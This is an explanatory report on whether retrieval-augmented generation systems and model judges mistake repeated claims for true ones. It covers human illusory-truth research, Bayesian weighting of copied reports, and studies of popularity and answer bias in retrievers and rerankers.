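# Do retrieval systems and model judges mistake frequency for truth?

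## The illusory truth effect and how retrieval systems answer questions

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before, whether or not it is true. Psychologists first reported it in 1977 and have replicated it many times since. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text word by word) uses them to write an answer. Such a system, like a person, is exposed to some claims once and others many times, and many of the repeats may be copies of a single original. Whether the parts of the system favor a claim because it appears often has to be tested by experiment. The research on people supplies most of the vocabulary and a standard of comparison.

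### The effect in people

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) reported the first experiment on the illusory truth effect. In three sessions, each two weeks apart, participants read 60 statements and rated how sure they were that each was true or false. The statements, on politics, sports, the arts and other topics, were plausible but too obscure for most college students to know. Some statements appeared in every session and others did not. Ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while ratings of the unrepeated statements stayed the same. Without the unrepeated statements as a control, the rise might only have meant that people grow more trusting as they get used to the task.

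Most later experiments have an exposure phase, in which people read some statements, and a test phase, in which they rate those statements mixed with new ones. Researchers can then measure the effect as the rise in a statement's rating from its first to its second appearance, or as the gap at test between repeated and new statements. *The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies and found that the gap was larger than the rise. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2010 figures as 0.39 standard deviations for the rise and 0.50 or 0.53, depending on the analysis, for the gap. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings scatter.

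Ye and colleagues' own analysis covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. They estimated an effect size of 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44) after correcting for small studies with weak or null results that seemed to be missing from the literature. The effect is small and varies a good deal with the material. It was 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but only 0.17 for news headlines. Repeating a statement in different words had at least as large an effect as repeating it verbatim, though only 16 of the 366 results came from reworded statements.

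Repeating a statement makes people believe it more, but the added effect of each repetition shrinks quickly. In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, Hassan and Barber (2021) showed people obscure trivia statements up to 27 times and asked them a week later to rate how true the statements were, from 1 to 6.

| Earlier showings | Mean rating, first experiment (51 people) | Mean rating, second experiment (57 people) |
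|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single earlier showing raised ratings by 0.62 points. The next eight showings together added 0.52, and the eighteen after those added 0.09. A logarithmic curve fitted the ratings better than a straight line in both experiments. All the statements were true, and nobody seemed to be promoting them. When someone does seem to be promoting a claim, repetition can also make people suspicious, which partly offsets its effect. Hassan and Barber describe an earlier study in which a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme repeated one claim about its benefits up to seven times. Repetition strengthened readers' belief in the claim, but they also began to suspect that the speaker was trying to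 persuade them and trusted the speaker less.

### Fluency, knowledge and attention to accuracy

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. A statement is easier to read the second time, and the reader takes this ease as a sign that it is true, without recognizing that the ease comes from having read it before. This habit is often sensible, and *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues that it improves accuracy where sources are mostly reliable.

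Some of the evidence for fluency comes from experiments without repetition. Hassan and Barber report that people also give higher truth ratings to statements in an easy-to-read font or in easily understood speech, although other ways of changing legibility have given mixed results. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect* reports that people read repeated items faster and also lean towards the answer "true". Ye and colleagues point to experiments in which the effect reversed after participants learned to associate ease with falsehood.

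Fluency is one of several explanations for the illusory truth effect. Another, which *Illusory implications* traces to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, is that people at first believe any idea they entertain and need a further step to reject it. A third, the referential theory, is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between the concepts in a statement, which makes the statement more coherent the next time. This theory is compatible with fluency, since a more coherent statement is also easier to process, and it explains why a reworded repetition can increase belief as much as an exact one.

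Fluency is also used to explain the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something neutral and unfamiliar more after repeated contact with it. This effect is easy to confuse with the illusory truth effect in an experiment. If familiarity raises every favourable rating, so that a repeated statement also seems more likeable, more important and better written, then a higher truth rating is not evidence of a specific effect on belief. To separate the two effects, experimenters have to collect ratings of truth and of some other quality for the same repeated and new statements, whether the raters are people or language models. The experiments that reversed the illusory truth effect are some evidence that in humans it concerns truth in particular, because a general liking for the familiar would not turn into disbelief when people learn that statements that are easy to process tend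 to be false.

Repetition can make a claim seem truer even to people who know it is false, such as the claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) tested statements that people knew to be true or false and statements they were unsure about, and repetition raised truth ratings for both kinds. They then compared two models of how people judge truth. In the first, people search their memory and rely on fluency only if the search fails. In the second, people rely on fluency first, and if that settles the matter, they do not consult what they know.

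Write K for the probability that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge, F for the probability that fluency produces the answer "true", and G for the probability of guessing "true" when neither happens. The probability of calling a false statement true is then:

Knowledge first: (1 − K) × F + (1 − K) × (1 − F) × G

Fluency first: F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

Suppose K is 0.8, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance of accepting the falsehood then rises from 11% to 13% in the knowledge-first model and from 19% to 37% in the fluency-first model. So the order greatly affects how well knowledge protects the public from believing a repeated falsehood.

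Fazio and colleagues' data favoured the fluency-first model, but later work has reopened the question. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) again found evidence, in three experiments, that repetition makes people worse at telling true from false. But once they allowed K to differ between true and false statements, they could not rule out the knowledge-first model. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) makes a similar allowance and reports two new experiments, with 324 participants, that favour the knowledge-first model. Prior knowledge does not remove the effect, but how much firm knowledge reduces it is still disputed.

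Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it makes a clearer difference. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) asked 527 people simply to read 60 statements about products of invented brands. Each statement was labelled as advertising, labelled as the result of a scientific study, or given no source. Shortly afterwards, participants rated these statements as truer than 60 new ones. The labels made no significant difference to this effect, which was about as large for advertising as for scientific results. In a second experiment, 519 other people judged the truth of each statement when they first saw it, and later rated repeated and new statements about equally true. Bell and colleagues suggest that people sometimes remember their earlier judgment of a statement and rely on that instead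 of on how easy the statement is to process.

Ye and colleagues' pooled data show the same pattern. The effect was 0.10, with an interval that includes zero, when people rated truth at first exposure, and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting a statement was. The protection may not last, since the effect had returned after a week in an earlier experiment. General warnings that some statements might be false made no measurable difference. Telling people that a particular statement was false reversed the effect on average, although a bare "false" or "disputed" label seemed to do little.

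### How a retrieval system answers a question

A hypothetical case shows where repetition could matter in a RAG system. A news agency reports that the tap water in the town of Eastmere contains more lead than the law allows. Five websites reprint the story, some word for word and some with light edits. A university laboratory takes its own samples, finds that the lead is below the limit, and publishes a report denying the claim. Someone then asks the system whether Eastmere's tap water contains too much lead.

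Each reprint is a copy, meaning a document that repeats an earlier one, whether verbatim, edited or reworded, and adds no separately gathered information. The agency and the laboratory are independent sources because they gathered their information separately, so an error in one does not cause the same error in the other. There are five documents against one, but only one independent source on each side.

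The **collection** is everything the system can search, which may be a company's manuals or a large part of the web. Operators usually split long documents into passages and index them. Unless someone removes duplicates at this stage, the five reprints become separate entries, with nothing to show that they came from the same source.

The **retriever** scores the documents in the collection against the query and returns the highest-scoring ones. Some retrievers match words, and give more weight to rare words than to common ones. Others convert the query and every document into long lists of numbers, or embeddings, which lie close together when the texts have similar content, and then measure the distance between them. In both designs a document's score depends mostly on its own text and the query. A reprint does not score higher because four others exist. (In a word-matching retriever the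 copies do make their own words slightly more common in the collection, which changes the scores a little.)

Frequency can still affect the score through the retriever's training. Many retrievers learn from examples of queries paired with suitable documents, and if famous names fill those examples, the retriever may come to favour them. This is popularity bias, which means treating entities, documents or sources better when they are well known or often mentioned. It does not require any copies, so a single article about a famous city could benefit from it, while five reprints about little-known Eastmere might not.

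Many systems then apply a **reranker**, a slower and more exact model that reorders the documents the retriever returned. It typically processes the query and one document together, so it can pick up details that comparing two separate embeddings misses. Like the retriever, most rerankers score each document separately, so each copy of a document gets its own score, and the number of copies doesn't raise it.

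Copies can keep other documents out of the results because the system passes on only the **top k**, the k highest-ranked documents. Suppose k is 5, each reprint scores 0.82 and the laboratory's report scores 0.80. The reprints fill all five places, and the next component receives no sign that anyone disagrees. With only one reprint in the collection, the report would have come second and been passed on. If the report scores 0.84 instead, it takes first place and four reprints follow it. In each case, no component has assessed whether the water contains lead.

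The **generator** is the language model that writes the answer. Its input, the prompt, contains the query and the top k documents, which appear together here for the first time. Perhaps four assert the claim and one denies it. The model may choose the answer that the most documents support, which is majority following. The repetition effect is broader and covers any change in a system's answer or rating when a claim is repeated and nothing else is added. An experimenter can tell a strict majority rule from a gradual response by keeping the laboratory's report in the prompt and raising the number of reprints from two to five. The same answer has the majority throughout, so a model that only followed the majority would not change its answer or its confidence.

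The generator also has parametric knowledge, which is what a model can state from its training alone. If the reprints were online when the developer gathered the training text, the model may have processed the claim five times and the denial once. Five occurrences might have no effect, and developers often filter out duplicates. But a rumour on thousands of pages could influence the answer even when the retriever returns nothing about it.

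The last component is the **model judge**, a language model asked to rate, compare or verify claims, answers or documents. Developers use judges to grade a system's answers in testing, and some systems run one before an answer reaches the user. If the judge receives the answer "yes, there is too much lead" together with the five documents, it sees the same four-to-one split as the generator. If it receives only the answer, it has to rely on its own parametric knowledge, which may come from much the same web pages as the generator's. Its agreement would then be weak confirmation, because both models could share the same mistake.

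A RAG system that answers "yes" reaches the conclusion a person might reach after reading the story on five websites, but the cause may be different. Hasher and colleagues' participants rated a statement as truer when they encountered it again two weeks later. The leading explanation involves a feeling of ease, which plays no part when the laboratory's report is lost at the cut-off. Majority following is closer to counting votes, since all the documents are present at once. Repetition in training most resembles the human experiments, because text that occurs often in training tends to become more probable to the model. Researchers have begun to test whether more probable claims also get higher truth ratings.

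The causes should produce different patterns. Human ratings rise most at the first repetition and then level off. A cut-off produces a sudden change when the copies take the last free place, and a majority rule produces one when the majority changes. The causes also need different remedies. Removing four of the five reprints from the collection would bring the laboratory's report back into the top five, but it would not change what the generator or the judge had already learned in training.

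## When repetition is evidence and when it is not

A system can be right to become more confident when a claim is repeated. If five laboratories had each sampled Eastmere's tap water and found too much lead, their reports would deserve far more trust than a single report, but five reprints of one news story deserve about as much trust as the story alone. We therefore need to work out how much a system's confidence should have changed before we can call its response a mistake.

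### The weight of agreeing reports

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence, can be used to work out when repetition is evidence. The odds on a claim after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader starts with a belief of 0.5, and every source is right with probability r. One report that asserts the claim has a likelihood ratio of r / (1 − r). With r = 0.7 the ratio is 7/3, and belief rises to 0.70. For n reports that all assert the claim, the ratio depends on where they came from:

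Independent reports: rⁿ / (1 − r)ⁿ

Copies of one report: r / (1 − r)

Unknown origin: [c × r + (1 − c) × rⁿ] / [c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × (1 − r)ⁿ]

Here c is the probability that all n reports are copies of one original, and the formula assumes that they are otherwise independent.

If three independent sources are each right with probability 0.70, they are all right with probability 0.343 and all wrong with probability 0.027, so their agreement raises belief in the claim to 0.93. Three copies of one source are right or wrong together, so belief stays at 0.70. If the probability of copying, c, is 0.60, belief comes to about 0.745. This is lower than the 0.79 obtained by averaging 0.70 and 0.93 with weights of 60 and 40, because agreement makes copying more likely. Copies always agree, while three independent sources of this quality agree only 37% of the time, so seeing agreement raises the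 probability of copying from 0.60 to 0.80.

| Agreeing reports | Independent | Copies | 60% chance of copies | False claims copied more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.700 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.700 | 0.729 | 0.613 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.700 | 0.706 | 0.553 |

In the fourth column, belief peaks at three reports and then falls back towards 0.70, because ten agreeing reports almost certainly have one origin. In the last column, publishers no longer copy true and false claims equally often. There c is 0.4 for true claims and 0.8 for false ones, which still averages 0.6. Each additional report now lowers belief, and ten reports are much weaker evidence than one.

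More agreement can also lower confidence in a claim, even when no source has copied another. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, in *Too good to be true* (2016), imagine a laboratory test of whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy. The test is wrong 30% of the time, and 1% of pots have a contaminated clay that nearly always tests as British. Confidence in a British origin peaks at five positive results out of five and then falls towards 0.5, because a longer run of positives suggests contamination. When they apply the same model to witnesses at a police line-up, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three, even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased against the suspect.

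*Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*, a reply on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls these conclusions mostly reasonable but somewhat exaggerated, and questions whether more witnesses could reduce the evidence to a random guess. The fall to 0.5 depends on the strong assumption that the hidden fault removes all information from the test. Gunn and colleagues note that if a contaminated test keeps some accuracy, confidence first falls and then rises again.

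### What counts as a mistake

A system that reads several documents rarely has information about how likely they are to be copies. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that this lack of information limits any method. When two sources that are each right 70% of the time give identical reports, the correct belief is 0.700 if one is a copy and 0.845 if they are independent. The text is the same in both cases, so a method given only the text must return the same answer. The best compromise, about 0.772, is off by 0.072 either way. It would be unfair to fault a system for failing to recognize copies when nothing in its input distinguishes them from independent reports.

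This report therefore says a system makes a mistake about repetition when additional reports change its confidence by clearly more or less than they justify, given the information in its input. If the input states that five articles reprint one agency story, the last four should not change the system's confidence, unless there is reason to think that publishers reprint true stories more readily than false ones. If the input does not say where the reports came from, a range of responses is defensible, but it is a mistake to treat the reports as certainly independent where copying is common.

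In the Eastmere case, suppose the news agency and the university laboratory are each right 70% of the time. Their reports cancel out, so belief that the water contains too much lead should stay at 0.5. A system that counts the five reprints as five sources reaches 0.97. A system could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss five separate laboratory reports because their wording is similar.

Retrievers and rerankers produce rankings, so this standard doesn't apply to them directly. They fail in a corresponding way when copies push an independent source out of the top k results.

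### Reports that are only partly dependent

Many reports are only partly independent of each other. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two friends who both predict a storm after hearing a weather forecast that is right 80% of the time. The first friend's prediction raises belief in a storm from 50% to 68%. The second friend's raises it to 82% if the two heard different forecasts, and to 76% if they heard the same one. The second friend adds something even when the forecast is shared, because either friend might have passed it on wrongly. Similarly, two reporters who each read the agency's test results would be slightly stronger evidence than one.

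Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculate how quickly this extra value disappears as errors become correlated. Three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time, are worth three independent reports if the correlation between their errors is 0. They are worth 1.70 independent reports if it is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and 1 if it is 1.

Counting each source once, a common remedy for double counting, can discard real evidence. Shao and colleagues compared counting every report with keeping only the earliest report from each source. Counting every report came closer to the exact answer at a correlation of 0.3, but was further off at 0.6. But Bara shows that no number of reports drawn from one document can contain more information about the world than the document itself.

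### Majorities and the number of believers

The classic argument for following a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it for a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. Its premises are that each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. The probability of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

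If voters judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. If ten of the eleven copy the first, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

Voters who never copy each other are still not independent if they rely on the same evidence, because misleading evidence can lead them all to the same error. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that relying on the same evidence is normal in courtrooms and on many expert panels.

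Applying the theorem separately to each set of shared circumstances can restore independence, but it can also violate the competence premise. Suppose everyone who investigated Eastmere's water used the same faulty test kit. Given that kit, their remaining errors may well be independent, but each investigator is more likely to be wrong than right, so a larger group makes a wrong majority more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and says that realistic problems almost never satisfy both premises.

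Epistemologists have asked whether the number of people who believe something matters once we know where their beliefs came from. In *Experts* (2001), a common starting point, Goldman criticized the idea that a novice should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that going by the numbers is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle Goldman relied on, about opinions that are not independent, is not true in general.

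Jennifer Lackey has raised a similar objection, which Barnett illustrates in *Belief Dependence* with a story about a logic exam. Beth works out an answer and Chad copies it. If Chad copied blindly, his answer seems to add no evidence for an onlooker who already knows Beth's. But Chad may have checked her working, or at least considered whether she was good at logic before trusting her. In either case, his agreement is some evidence that she is right.

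Barnett replies by defining dependence in terms of what an observer could have predicted. A second opinion depends completely on a first if, before learning either, the observer could be certain that the second would follow from the first. Chad's agreement therefore adds no support if he was sure to copy, but it adds some if he might have refused to copy a weak student.

This definition also covers people who have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who judge the sex of a chick by the same method. The method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies it. Their unanimous verdict deserves a confidence of 0.9, the same as one person's verdict would.

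The number of believers therefore matters only to the extent that some of them might have disagreed. A website that automatically publishes everything a news agency sends adds no evidence for the agency's story, while an editor who checks stories and rejects some of them adds a little. Agreement between dependent sources can even be stronger evidence than agreement between independent ones. Barnett describes two sources that are each right five times out of six. Their agreement justifies a confidence of 0.96 if they are independent, but certainty if their strengths are so different that they never make the same error.

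### How common copying is in news

How much weight a reader should give to agreeing news reports depends on how often publishers copy each other. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text at different outlets. Their software linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. Of the 12,243 groups of copies, 7,550 involved only two outlets and 165 involved more than ten.

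The figure is probably too low. The sample contained only about 28% of the collection it came from, so it left out copies of many articles, and software that compares wording misses rewritten stories.

Some of the links were errors. Metales and colleagues labelled 150 linked pairs by the reason for the resemblance:

- 52 carried the same news agency story.
- 40 came from outlets with the same owner.
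- 22 were other licensed material, such as columns.
- 8 reproduced the same press release or statement.
- 1 came from an aggregator that had republished another outlet's article.
- 27 were detector errors, in which different stories shared standard text such as a login page or a paywall notice.

82% of the links reflected real dependence. When the researchers deleted lines that recurred in many articles, that figure rose to 97%, and the overall share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%. An AI assistant had drafted the labels, but two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was really dependent.

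The 18.9% is a share of all articles, but a reader who has found two articles on the same event needs to know how often such a pair has a single source. Metales and colleagues' second set of labelled pairs, differently worded articles that seemed to cover the same event, comes closer to measuring this. Of the pairs that were clear and did concern the same event, 100 were independent and 63, or 39%, came from the same source. If we treat 39% as the chance that two agreeing reports are copies, belief with r = 0.7 is 0.77 instead of 0.845. This is a rough figure. The selection left out near-identical articles, which makes 39% too low, but many of the same-source articles added their own details, so they were not pure copies.

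### The case for trusting frequency

Even so, a reasonable defence of relying on frequency is that true claims are usually repeated more than false ones, and that readers often cannot see where a claim came from, so the number of times it appears is one of the few clues they have.

One argument for treating repetition as evidence is that independent sources are more likely to agree on the right answer than on the same wrong one. Suppose a question has one right answer and ten wrong ones, and two independent sources are each right 70% of the time, with their errors spread evenly. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time, compared with 84% for a yes-or-no question. Agreement between a source and its copy doesn't add this evidence, because the copy repeats any error in the original.

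Another argument for counting copies as evidence is that editors choose what to reprint. Suppose 30% of true agency stories and 10% of false ones reach ten or more websites. If a story spreads this widely, the probability that it is true rises from 0.70 to 0.875, even though every website only copied it. If the two percentages were swapped, the probability would fall to 0.44. Copies can therefore be evidence for or against a story, depending on whether true or false stories spread more easily in the collection.

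Metales and colleagues measured how much news outlets copy, but did not check which articles were true. They also simulated a system learning from a stream of true and false reports, in which each copied lie had ten copies and half of the true claims had only one source each. A rule that accepted any claim after three reports accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. The simulation shows the errors that counting reports can cause when the reports aren't independent, but it doesn't estimate how often that happens in real collections.

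The second premise, that readers often cannot see where a claim came from, is largely correct. Bara's proof supports it, and Pilditch and colleagues describe a further difficulty. When a third person combines two friends' reports and passes on only a conclusion, the standard Bayesian method cannot work out how much weight that conclusion deserves, so someone has to supply the weight from outside the calculation.

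Several reports should not be counted as independent just because their origin is unknown. With r = 0.7, three agreeing reports justify a belief of 0.90 only if the chance that they are copies is below 5%. Sometimes there is some evidence of copying, such as an agency credit, a common owner or a run of identical sentences. Bara adds that such information is limited, because publishers can conceal or falsify where a story came from, and two reports with no recorded source in common may still share an unrecorded one.

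### What a fair experiment must hold fixed

Adding copies of a document to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, and it may change the opposing document's position or increase the number of outlets shown. To attribute a change in the answer to repetition, an experimenter has to hold these factors fixed or vary them separately.

| Hold fixed | What could otherwise explain the change | Example of a control |
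|---|---|---|
| Content | Extra reports may contain new facts or arguments | Metales and colleagues repeat one report word for word |
| Wording | Varied wording may suggest separate reporting | Shao and colleagues use either one sentence pattern or six with the same meaning |
| Number of sources | More reports may also mean more sources | Bara varies the number of reports and the number of sources separately |
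| Prompt length | A longer prompt may change answers whatever it contains | Metales and colleagues add seven unrelated reports to three copies, to match the length of ten |
| Position | A model may give more weight to what comes first or last | Shao and colleagues put the reports in random order |
| Prior knowledge | A model may already know or doubt the claim | Metales and colleagues use claims about invented people |

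Bara had a language model read short memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue, then combined the estimates as if they were independent. When all the estimates came from one memo, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one estimate but only 26% of the time with 32. Bara then kept the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos. When each estimate had its own memo, the intervals contained the true revenue 93% of the time. The overconfidence came from treating estimates with a shared source as independent, not from the number of estimates alone.

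Three copies under three outlet names look like three sources, so Metales and colleagues also tested three copies under a single name as a separate control.

Using invented subjects reduces the influence of a model's prior knowledge, but the model may still be more likely to accept some claims than others. Experimenters can check this by asking the model about each claim with no documents in the prompt. In Metales and colleagues' experiment, no model accepted more than 1% of the false claims about invented people when given no documents.

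Even with all these controls, an experiment can show that repetition changed an answer without showing whether the change was too large. To judge that, researchers also need to include in the prompt the starting probability, the reliability of the reports and how the reports depend on each other, as Shao and colleagues do. They can then compare the model's answer with an exact one.

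## What retrievers and rerankers favour

Retrievers and rerankers estimate relevance, which is how well a document matches a query. A relevant document can be wrong. The agency's story about Eastmere's water and the laboratory's denial are about equally relevant to a question about lead in that water, and the usual scoring methods cannot determine which is right. Frequency can still affect how documents rank. A document may mention famous people or places, repeat the words of the query, or exist in many copies. These affect the ranking differently, and only some of them change the document's score.

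### How the scores are computed

BM25, the standard word-matching method, adds up a contribution from each query word that occurs in a document:

Contribution of a word: IDF × f / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, A is the average document length in the collection, and k₁ and b are constants the operator chooses. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple version, log(N / (1 + n)), where N is the number of documents in the collection and n is the number that contain the word.

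*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) sets k₁ to 0.9 and b to 0.4. With these values, repeating a word within a document raises the score, but by less each time. In a document of average length, one occurrence contributes 0.53 of the word's IDF, two contribute 0.69, three 0.77 and ten 0.92, and the figure never reaches 1. In a document twice as long, one occurrence contributes 0.44.

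Copies of the document have the opposite effect, but it is tiny. Suppose a collection holds a million documents and 20 of them contain the word "Eastmere". Five more reprints lower the word's IDF from 10.77 to 10.56, using natural logarithms. The word then adds 2% less to the score of every document that contains it, including the reprints and the laboratory's report.

Dense retrievers compare embeddings, usually with a dot product, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. If the query's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), a document at (0.5, 0.9) scores 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02, and a document at (0.9, 0.1) scores 0.62. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

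The rules for turning text into an embedding are learned from example queries. Training adjusts them so that the passage labelled as relevant to each query scores higher than other passages. Any property that tends to distinguish labelled passages from the rest can influence the scores, even if it is unrelated to answering the query.

Pointwise rerankers score each document separately. A pairwise reranker, as *ListConRanker* (2025) describes it, takes the query and two passages and picks the better match, and a sorting procedure turns these choices into a ranking. A listwise reranker, often a general-purpose language model, takes many candidates at once and returns them in a new order. Because a language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, it may have to handle a long list in overlapping windows. *RankLLM* (2025), which presents a software package for reranking, illustrates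 this with a window of four documents that moves two places at a time. Only pairwise and listwise rerankers could respond to another candidate making the same claim, and only listwise rerankers can process several repetitions together.

None of these methods measures whether a passage is true. In an experiment that shows the effect, Zahweh and colleagues took 100 documents of five passages each and made a revised version of each document, with wrong answers replacing the original ones in two passages. They loaded both versions into a RAG system and asked it 500 questions, 200 of them about altered passages.

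| Ranking method | Altered passage in top five (200 questions) | Passage with the right answer in top five (500 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense retriever | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Pointwise reranker | 69.5% | 76.8% |
| Listwise reranker | 92.0% | 96.0% |

The listwise reranker was the best at finding both right and wrong answers. A reranker that measures relevance well should find both, because a passage that answers the question wrongly is still about the question.

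The standard tests of retrievers have the same limit. In the 2022 deep learning track of TREC, a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency NIST, assessors graded passages on a four-point scale from irrelevant to perfectly relevant. The top grade required a passage to be dedicated to the query and contain the exact answer (Craswell, Mitra and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track*). The assessors graded one passage from each group of near-duplicates, and the organizers gave the others the same grade. A system that filled its results with copies of one good passage could earn full credit for each.

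### Popular entities and familiar answers

Dense retrievers find documents about well-known entities more reliably than documents about obscure ones. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, tested this with simple questions, such as where a person was born, where an organization has its headquarters or who created a work. They measured how common an entity is by the number of Wikipedia links to it, and divided the questions into eight groups from common to rare. The dense retriever DPR did well on the most common entities but quickly got worse as entities became rarer. BM25 was less sensitive to rarity, since it can match an unfamiliar name exactly.

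Retrievers also confuse entities that share a name. *Automatic Creation of Named Entity Recognition Datasets by Querying Phrase Representations* (2022) cites an example from Chen and colleagues, in which retrievers returned documents about the company Apple for questions about a British rock band called Apple.

DPR is now an old system, but newer retrievers have the same problem. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) argues that retrievers are systematically weak on rare entities, so adding a retriever to a language model does not by itself make up for what the model has failed to learn about them. The paper proposes estimating the risk that the retriever will miss each entity and correcting for that risk when building the index.

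This form of popularity bias does not favour one side of a dispute about a single entity. If a dense retriever handles the name Eastmere badly, it may miss both the agency's story and the laboratory's report. The bias matters more when a question has several possible answers and some are better known than others.

Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, tested whether dense retrievers favour passages that contain a familiar answer. One of their queries asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy, an Indian politician. They compared the scores of two passages, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Both address the question and differ only in the answer. They kept only pairs for which the language model inside the retriever, given no passage, had rated the standard answer, here India, as more likely.

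If the answer did not affect the score, the passage with the familiar answer would score higher in 50% of pairs. In a second test, the familiar answer appeared in a passage about something else, such as "Mukul Roy died in India", while the passage naming Bulgaria still addressed citizenship. A retriever that scored passages only on their relevance to the question would never rank the off-topic passage higher.

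| Retriever | Familiar answer ranked first, both passages on the question | Familiar answer ranked first, but its passage off the question |
|---|---|---|
| DPR | 62.5% | 36.6% |
| Contriever | 72.3% | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 91.5% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 90.9% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 94.6% | 65.0% |

The other three retrievers ranged from 66% to 76% in the first test and from 39% to 43% in the second. In all eight, a passage had a larger advantage when the language model favoured its answer more strongly, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.52 in the first test. The correlations stayed positive when the researchers measured familiarity in the original language model, before any training for retrieval. This suggests that retrievers acquire some of the preference from the general text they were first trained on.

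These percentages apply only to pairs where the language model already leaned towards the standard answer. Such pairs made up between 59% and 84% of the candidates. The standard answer was also usually the true one, so the first test cannot separate a preference for familiar answers from a preference for true ones. A further test comes closer by using natural questions that have several correct answers. In it, all the evaluated retrievers tended to rank evidence for the answer the model had learned above evidence for equally correct answers it had not learned.

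The preference often helps because familiar answers are often right, but Avigad and colleagues point out that retrieval is least needed for questions with such answers. The preference does harm when the facts have changed since training, or when a well-known medical treatment pushes equally valid but less famous ones down the list. Answers that occur often in training text are probably more familiar to the model, but Avigad and colleagues measured only the model's preferences and did not count how often answers occurred.

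### Repeated words and missing answers

A document can also score higher by repeating a name that appears in the query. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of documents from Wikipedia articles in which annotators had marked the sentence that states each fact. For each of several suspected biases, they wrote 250 queries and compared the scores of two documents that differed in one respect.

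One test of repetition compared pairs of documents that began with the same sentence, which answered the query. One document continued with two sentences that named the subject again, and the other with two sentences from the same article that did not. For the query "Where was James Paul Maher born?", one document kept naming Maher and the other called him "he". Retrievers gave higher scores to the documents that repeated the name. In a separate analysis, scores rose with the number of mentions and fell with the length of the document.

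Both documents in this test contained the answer, so preferring the one with more mentions was harmless. Fayyaz and colleagues combined several biases to see whether they could outweigh the presence of an answer. One document named the subject twice, followed by a sentence that mentioned it without answering the query. When the query asked who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, this document repeated the title and said the game had received mixed reviews. The other document contained the sentence naming the publisher, Ubisoft, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it.

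Six of the eight retrieval models ranked the document with the answer above the other document in at most 2.4% of the 250 pairs. Two of those six, including the version of Contriever trained without labelled examples, did so in only one pair. The remaining two models, ColBERT v2 and ReasonIR-8B, did so in 7.6% and 8.0% of pairs.

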